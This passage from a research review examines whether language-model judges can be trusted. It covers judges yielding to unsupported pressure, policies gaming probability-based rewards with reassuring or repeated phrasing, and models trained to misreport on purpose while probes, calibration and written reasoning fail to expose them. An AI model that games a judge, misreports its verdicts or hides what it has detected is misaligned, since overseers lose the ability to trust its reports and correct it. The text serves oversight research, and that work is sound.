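Reasoning helps less when it doesn't lead the model to check the claim. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reason about images, using questions each model had answered correctly without pressure. When the prompt simply asserted a wrong answer, the models adopted it 58% of the time on average, ranging from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Some questions involved reading clocks or interpreting pathology images, where more reasoning may not settle what the picture shows.

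Islam and colleagues then gave the models back the reasoning they had written without pressure and let them answer again. On the mathematics questions, the models returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of the cases where they had abandoned it under pressure. The pressure had mostly worked by changing the models' reasoning, which then changed their answers.

This makes it hard for a developer to detect pressure from the probability of the final verdict. If pressure leads the model to reason that the solution is flawed, the model then assigns near certainty to the matching verdict. A p(YES) of 0.01 could therefore follow either swayed reasoning or honest checking.

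The developer can still count approvals across many lines of reasoning with and without the pressure. If the approval rates are 88% and 62%, as in the invented case, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors with ten lines under each condition, so the developer could easily miss it. With 32 lines under each, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors.

### Yielding and learning

A judge must be able to change its judgment, because people sometimes object for good reasons. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore requires that pressure alone leave the model's output distribution unchanged and that evidence change it. The first requirement is stricter than keeping the same verdict. A judge whose p(YES) falls from 0.88 to 0.62 under pressure alone fails it, even though it still writes "Yes".

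What counts as empty depends on the person objecting. Suppose a reviewer recognises sound and flawed solutions equally well and is right 80% of the time, independently of the judge. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's objection should lower the log odds of "correct" by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39$$

In the invented case, this takes the judge from 2.0 to 0.61, or a p(YES) of 0.65, so the push of 1.5 would be almost exactly right. If the reviewer were only guessing, the right shift would be zero. In either case, hearing the same reviewer repeat the objection should add nothing. The developer therefore can't tell from the size of a shift whether it was sycophantic without knowing how reliable the source is. *BASIL* (2025) follows this logic by comparing changes in log odds with a Bayesian standard.

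A test that nudges the model in two opposite directions needs less information. *SWAY* (2026) keeps the content the same and reverses which side the user favors. If the model agrees more with whichever side the user favors, the user's leaning must have caused the difference.

In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, one suggestion came from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". A Bayesian would treat that stranger's answer as evidence against the option named, but no suggestion pushed any model away from the option it named. Post-training taught the models to discount unreliable sources, but only a little.

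Who applies the pressure also matters in professional roles. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models play an auditor who estimates a company's reserves and is then challenged without new evidence. Under auditing standards, such an estimate should change only when new evidence arrives. The models revised their estimates when challenged by a senior partner, a peer or a reviewer from another firm, but in most cases not when challenged by the client's finance chief. A hint of career benefits made them revise less. Some models moved only toward the more cautious estimate, so a developer who tested pressure in only one direction could miss a weakness or exaggerate it.

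### Training against a judge

A model in training can exploit a judge without anyone intending it to. If the judge overrates long answers, for example, the model learns to write long answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell. For the simplest method, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, they fitted the true score as

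$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the original model, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit and $\beta$ is the rate at which the imitation's errors catch up. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from a larger pool would make the result worse.

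Those reward models gave continuous scores, so a continuous score does not prevent over-optimisation. The judges that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested caused no obvious collapse in 100 steps, but a longer run would give the model more chances to find the judge's errors.

### Is a finer reward easier to exploit?

Probabilities give a trained model more to learn from than verdicts do, but also more to exploit. Suppose a judge approves eight sampled solutions to a problem, and all eight contain the same error. With written verdicts, each solution gets a reward of 1. Because the rewards within the group are equal, GRPO does not update the model.

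Now suppose the reward is p(YES), and four of the solutions include a reassuring sentence, such as "Substituting back confirms this." They score 0.99, and the others score 0.98. GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives

$$\frac{0.99 - 0.985}{0.005} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.98 - 0.985}{0.005} = -1$$

These are the training signals the solutions would get if four were right and four were wrong. The sentence moved the judge's log odds by only 0.7, far too little to change a verdict, but training would reinforce it at full strength. Without the division by the standard deviation, the signal would be a hundred times weaker than in a group with four approvals and four rejections.

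The same sensitivity is useful when the small difference reflects quality. In tests by Wang and colleagues, expected scores usually broke ties in favor of the better answer. The remaining errors do little harm if they are random, because they average out over many examples, but errors with a shared cause, such as a bias toward confident wording, do more harm because they keep pushing training in the same direction.

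Using written verdicts instead of probabilities slows this kind of exploitation but doesn't stop it. If the developer samples the verdict rather than taking the most probable one, the average reward equals p(YES), so the reassuring sentence still raises the reward by 0.01 on average, though with more noise. Under greedy decoding, the sentence has no effect when all the verdicts are clear, but it will still change the verdict in some borderline cases.

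All this makes probabilities safer for picking among a few finished answers than for a long training run. Picking the best of five attempts only slightly favors answers that the judge overrates, but thousands of training steps push a model strongly toward producing them.

### Confidence as a reward

A developer can measure the probability a model assigns to a solution's final answer instead of asking the model for a verdict. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) give a model a problem and a solution's reasoning, then average the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. This is a string probability limited to the few tokens that matter most.

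They compared it with other readouts from Qwen2.5-7B on RewardMATH, where the model must pick the one correct solution out of ten:

| Readout | Correct solution picked |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.0% |
| String probability of the whole solution, adjusted for length | 2.1% |
| Written score | 13.3% |
| Verdict-token probability | 16.6% |
| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |

The string probability of the whole solution did worse than chance. Du and colleagues suggest this is because it includes many tokens unrelated to correctness. The written scores were usually high and often tied. The probability of the final answer did best, presumably because the model gives a wrong answer less probability when it detects that the reasoning doesn't support it. Still, this method picked the correct solution only 40.2% of the time with Qwen2.5-32B and 38.5% with the 72B model.

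Across eight models, the readout's accuracy correlated with the models' mathematical ability at 0.83. If that relationship continues, more capable overseers should judge better with this method. But the method needs a short final answer, which a code review or a safety report doesn't have.

Nobody had optimised these solutions against the score, and there is an obvious way to game it. A solution that states "so the answer is 42" several times before its last line makes "42" a very likely final answer, whether or not it is right. A model rewarded for confidence in its own answers can raise its reward even more easily, again by sharpening, which makes its probabilities more extreme without solving any more problems.

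Du and colleagues avoided this in their own training method by also using the answer key. They sampled several solutions to each problem, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and kept the pairs where the model's confidence differed most. Two rounds of training the 7B model to prefer the correct solution in each pair raised its RewardMATH score from 27.1% to 38.7%. This shows that confidence can help select training examples when the answers are known, but not that it would be a safe reward without them.

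### How long does a trained judge stay accurate?

A judge can also become less accurate because the models it judges improve, even without pressure or gaming. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on answers from newer ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model.

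Singh and colleagues trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On the mathematics problems, all nine were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer models than on answers from older ones. Using the largest model did not reliably reduce this drop in accuracy, since it had both the smallest drop and the largest, depending on the training method.

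The loss could mean that better models make subtler mistakes, or just that the newer answers look different from the training examples. Retraining on newer answers, which helps separate these explanations, improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In six of the nine cases, the retrained judge did at least as well on newer answers as the original had on older ones. Unfamiliarity therefore explains much of the loss, and training on newer answers can reverse it.

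The retrained judges also remained useful for older models' answers, on which their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on such answers. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers, instead of starting again, reduced the loss in all three models tested.

New questions often hurt the judges' performance more than new models did. Nearly all the judges did worse on problems absent from their training than on new answers to familiar problems. The largest judge lost the most, up to 10.2 points. An overseer will mostly see unfamiliar problems, so a familiar test set will probably overstate its accuracy.

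Singh and colleagues scored written verdicts, so their results don't show whether a judge's probabilities lose accuracy more slowly than its verdicts as newer models appear. There is little reason to expect this, since both depend on the judge recognising new kinds of mistakes. The newer models in the study had also never trained against these judges. A model that had would produce the unfamiliar answers the judge was most likely to overrate, and someone else would have to notice that they were wrong before the judge could be retrained.

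## If a judge misreports on purpose, would its probabilities or activations show it?

A judge that approves a flawed proof may have missed the flaw. Or it may have detected the flaw but lost that information in its answer, for example because "No" had a probability of 0.45 and greedy decoding output only the more likely "Yes". It may also have detected the flaw and be disposed to approve the proof anyway.

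Here, a language model judge has detected a flaw if its activations contain information that distinguishes the flawed proof from a sound one. It misreports on purpose if training or instructions have given it a stable tendency to write a verdict that conflicts with that information. Neither definition assumes that the judge has conscious intentions.

If the judge missed the flaw, no readout will reveal it. If the answer format lost the information, p(YES) can recover it, as when expected scores break ties between written scores. But p(YES) is only the probability of writing "Yes". A judge strongly disposed to approve a flawed proof has a high p(YES) for it, because the same disposition produces both the probability and the verdict. Asking the judge for its probabilities would not help either, since Song and colleagues found no sign that models have special access to them.

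### Traces of an imperfect disposition

A disposition to misreport may still leave traces in the probabilities. Suppose a judge starts with log odds of "Yes" of −3 for a flawed proof and +3 for a sound one, and a developer then trains it with a reward of 1 for one verdict and 0 for the other. By the reward formula for training with a KL penalty, this moves the log odds by 1/β toward the rewarded verdict, or by 10 if β = 0.1:

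| Verdict that training rewards | Flawed proof, log odds | Flawed proof, p(YES) | Sound proof, log odds | Sound proof, p(YES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Always "Yes" | 7 | 0.9991 | 13 | 0.999998 |
| Always the false verdict | 7 | 0.9991 | −7 | 0.0009 |

A judge trained to approve everything writes "Yes" for both a sound proof and a flawed one, but it still assigns the sound proof a higher p(YES), so a developer could tell them apart by comparing log odds. A judge trained to give false verdicts assigns the flawed proof the higher p(YES), so its probabilities are as misleading as its verdicts. In practice, even the approving judge's probabilities might not distinguish the proofs, because training could instead teach it to ignore the proof and approve anything from a certain source. If the judge reasons before answering, its verdict probabilities will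 usually be too close to 0 or 1 for a developer to detect a small difference.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied how consistently a model can misreport on purpose. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and falsely to one who claims to be a rival. With instructions alone, Gemma-2-9B gave rivals a false answer 79.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 93.7%, so a developer who knew the bit would have noticed the inconsistency. After reinforcement learning, Gemma gave rivals a false answer to every test question in all three training runs.

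Such thorough misreporting was hard to produce. Only Gemma learned it reliably with the original training recipe, and the other models that did needed changes to the recipe. In two other runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so their verdicts to rivals contained no information about the truth, although their activations still did.

### What probes add for honest judges

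A probe reads those activations. The simplest kind takes the list of numbers $x$ that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one token, and computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log odds into a probability. The developer fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples with known labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and leaves the judge itself unchanged. Because the probe has its own weights, its score can differ from p(YES) even though both come from the same run of the judge.

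Gulati and Wunder compared the two on mathematics solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They recorded the outputs of the judge's attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens, at the position of the verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated correct from incorrect training examples and trained small neural networks on them. The table shows the share of all errors caught when a person reviews the lowest-scoring 5% of answers. The last column is what a perfect ranking would catch, which is 5% divided by the error rate:

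| Judge and problems | p(YES) | Probe | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

The probe increased the share of errors caught by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. The gains on MATH look small because the judges made so many errors there that a 5% review could catch only a small share of them. For Llama on MATH, nearly every answer the probe selected for review was wrong, so its ranking was close to the best possible.

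The probes usually lost their advantage over p(YES) on new kinds of problems. When Gulati and Wunder fitted a probe on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe fitted on the kind of problem being tested. p(YES), which needs no fitting, outperformed the transferred probe in five of six cases. In the worst case, Llama's probe fell from 0.865 to 0.595 on MATH. A crude detector using only surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits, reached 0.771 after the same transfer. The two sets also differed in the models' numerical precision and the permitted solution length, so the change of problems may not explain the whole loss.

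The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of marked answers, while p(YES) used none. A classifier trained on p(YES) and the surface features might have narrowed the gap.

### Calibration and ratings

*Calibrating LLM Judges*, a study from Meta, tested probes on judges that reason before comparing two answers. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token, using the Brier penalty, to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. They compared it with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict. These are the calibration errors on tasks like those used to fit the probe and on two new benchmarks:

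| Judge and source of confidence | Familiar tasks | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B, ten runs | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, stated | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, ten runs | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probe was clearly better calibrated on the familiar tasks and on JudgeBench, and it needed only one run. It was worse calibrated on RewardBench, where judges are right more often. Their usual high confidence happened to match their accuracy there, while the probe's estimates were too low.

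The probe was better calibrated, but not much better at telling good verdicts from bad ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.71 for Qwen 32B, compared with 0.58 and 0.69 for stated confidence. It had the highest AUROC for five of the seven judges tested, but never beat the next best method by more than 0.02. The probe had mainly learned how often a judge of this kind is right, which helps a developer set a threshold but is little use for finding which verdicts are wrong.

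Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared four ways of scoring one answer at a time. They call the three that do not rely on written scores "latent judges". A judge was right if it gave the better of two answers the higher score, and they broke ties at random for the written scores. The table shows average accuracy over ten benchmarks:

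| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | p(YES) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Prometheus did not follow the prompts that asked for only a number or "yes", so its output probabilities were useless. Its activations still showed which answer was better, so the judge clearly had information that its answer format lost.

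The probes did worse than the written scores when the task was to match people's or GPT-4's ratings of single answers. For Phi-4, the correlation with those ratings was 0.46 for the probe and 0.59 for the written score. For Qwen3 14B, it was 0.48 for the probe and 0.53 for the written score. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training pushed the probes' scores toward the extremes.

What a probe detects also depends on the labels used to train it. Girrbach and colleagues fitted these probes to pairs of replies that GPT-4 had rated. In another version, they labelled replies from strong models "good" and replies from weak models "bad", and the probes worked almost as well. A probe can do well on such labels by recognising a strong model's style, and a flawed proof can be written in that style too.

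### The truth or the judge's opinion?

Gulati and Wunder admit that they cannot tell what their probe detects. The judge is usually right about whether a solution is correct, so a probe fitted to correctness labels could have learned to detect the judge's opinion instead.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes read an answer's correctness or the model's own judgement of it, using answers where the two conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question and asked the model whether it believed each one. The test cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A probe that reads correctness should score the rejected correct answers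 higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

Lu first built a probe from the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, without using any information about the model's opinions. When trained on one subject and tested on the other, the probe followed the model's opinion, ranking wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that ordering.

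Lu then tried to isolate correctness by comparing only answers on which the model's opinion was the same:

$$w_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{\text{correct, endorsed}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, endorsed}}) + (\mu_{\text{correct, rejected}} - \mu_{\text{wrong, rejected}})\big]$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for that group. On the conflicting answers in the other subject, this probe's AUROC for correctness was between 0.17 and 0.44, below chance every time. The corresponding probe for the model's opinion reached 0.57 to 0.93. More elaborate probes might do better, and Lu deliberately selected unusual cases, so these figures don't show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use. But they do suggest that a correctness probe often agrees with the judge when the judge is sincerely mistaken.

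*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze it, and tracked its score after the user replied. The score moved with the answer the model settled on, so pressure that changes a judge's answer may also change the probe's score. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

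A probe that reads the judge's opinion would be enough to catch misreports, since it could show that the judge considers a proof flawed even when the judge writes "Yes." But Lu measured the models' opinions by asking for a yes or no. When models answer honestly, their opinions match the answers they are about to give, so the probe might have learned to predict the answer instead of reading the opinion.

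### Probes on models that answer falsely

Early results were encouraging. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked, without using labels, for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. However, the method might instead find a direction that tracks what a typical reader would believe, because that also assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation.

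Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC that the models' answers lost when "Bob" appeared. For example, if the answers' AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.45, recovering 89% of the loss would bring it back to about 0.90. On questions harder than those used to fit the probe, the figure was 75%. This is the best evidence here that a probe can detect the correct answer when a model gives a false one, but the researchers had trained the models to make these errors and knew what triggered them.

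Jayabahu's game shows how a probe can fail when a developer has only honest cases to train it on. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on allies could have learned to detect either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1, and a probe that detects the answer the model should give will rank the truth backwards.

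This happened with the reward-trained Gemma. At the final layer, probes fitted on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when a rival asked. A developer might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. But probes fitted on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same test cases. They also did so for the Llama and Mistral models that gave every rival the same answer. (These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come only from including rivals.)

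Testing a probe on additional honest cases doesn't reveal the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu fitted one probe under a standard prompt and another under a different prompt. Both read the bit perfectly when an ally asked under the second prompt. When a rival asked, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The choice of layer also matters. In some of the models Jayabahu plotted, the final-layer probe ranked the truth backwards, but in each of these a probe fitted only on allies still recovered the bit perfectly at some earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues also got their best results from the middle layers. But a developer without examples of known misreports cannot check which layer to trust.

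The secret bit appears in the prompt, so Jayabahu's successful probes may have only detected a stored copy of it, whereas a judge has to work out whether a proof is sound. In versions of the game where the model had to infer the bit, no model learned to deceive reliably, so the experiment could not properly test whether probes work when the model has to work out the answer.

A developer could train a copy of a judge to misreport on problems with known answers and include those cases when fitting the probe. This would at least remove the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game. The probe still might not recognise a disposition to misreport that arose in some other way, and there is little reason to be confident that it would if it loses much of its AUROC between two sets of mathematics problems.

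Some newer methods replace the probe with a more capable way to read a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes decoders that learn to interpret another model's activations, and proposes training a second persona inside a model to report on that model's internal states. The decoders and the persona must also learn from examples, so the same question arises about what those examples teach them.

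### When people supply the labels

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described the general problem before most of these experiments, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering in some form.

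The developer therefore trains a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal state. People label the training examples. One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates what the model has worked out into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on correctly labelled examples, so those examples favour neither reporter, but the human simulator fits wrongly labelled examples better.

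A judge of long proofs could present the same problem. Suppose again that half the proofs are sound and that the graders accept every sound proof and 40% of the flawed ones. This time, suppose also that the judge's activations show which proofs are flawed and which flaws the graders will miss. A probe that detects flaws agrees with the graders' labels on 80% of the proofs, while one that predicts the graders' verdicts agrees on all of them. Fitting a probe to these labels therefore selects the one that predicts the verdicts.

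Calibration training has the same weakness. When graders accept a convincing but flawed proof, the judge's Brier penalty is 1 if it reports a 0% chance that the proof is sound and 0 if it reports 100%. Over all the proofs, accurate reports would have an average penalty of 0.20, and reports that match the graders' verdicts would have a penalty of 0. So calibration training makes an uncertain judge more honest on problems with an answer key, but it can train a capable judge to misreport on problems without one. It is also riskier than fitting a probe, because it changes the judge, while a badly fitted probe can be discarded.

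Using only proofs that the graders can check reliably removes the pressure to copy their mistakes. Both kinds of probe then fit the labels perfectly, and the training method determines which one results. Mallen and colleagues' result on harder questions is some evidence that a probe fitted to easy cases can still track the truth. But their models erred in response to a keyword, not by predicting what people would overlook.

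The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers one way to make training more likely to produce the direct translator. A human simulator ignores any part of the model's internal state that people can't see in the video, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers vary with those hidden parts. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the hidden parts only as a source of random numbers, to pick among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, but they don't report anything the model has worked out.

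Christiano and colleagues argue that good performance on human labels cannot rule out that training has produced a human simulator. They do not claim that ordinary training would produce one, because they are looking for methods that work even in the worst case. Their argument applies to any readout a developer trains on such labels, whether a written confidence, a reserved token or a probe.

### What the written reasoning can show

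A developer without access to activations can still read the judge's reasoning, if the judge writes any. The same model produces the reasoning and the verdict, so a tendency to misreport could affect both. But a judge that needs several steps to find a flaw may have to write them down. GPT-5.6 Luna could solve most of Yang and colleagues' harder puzzles only by reasoning. If finding a flaw is as hard for a judge, the judge could not easily detect it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

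The reasoning must also affect the verdict to be worth reading. Reasoning evidently affected most of the mathematics answers that Islam and colleagues restored by giving models back their earlier reasoning. A developer could test a judge similarly by removing a step that identifies a flaw and checking whether the verdict changes.

A judge's reasoning can also openly contradict its verdict, as GPT-5.6 Terra's lists of evidence often did in Xu's experiment. A reviewer can check such evidence directly, so a contradiction is easier to act on than a p(YES) close to 1. But none of these models had been trained to mislead, so the results show only that recent models' reasoning can be informative when nothing discourages it.

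A capable judge could, however, detect an easy flaw without writing out its reasoning, and then argue for the opposite verdict. As judges improve, they will detect more flaws this way. Training could also make the written reasoning less informative if graders reward arguments that look sound. The same reward formula that raises p(YES) for polished solutions would then make a judge more likely to write a clean argument for approval and less likely to mention a flaw that the graders had missed.
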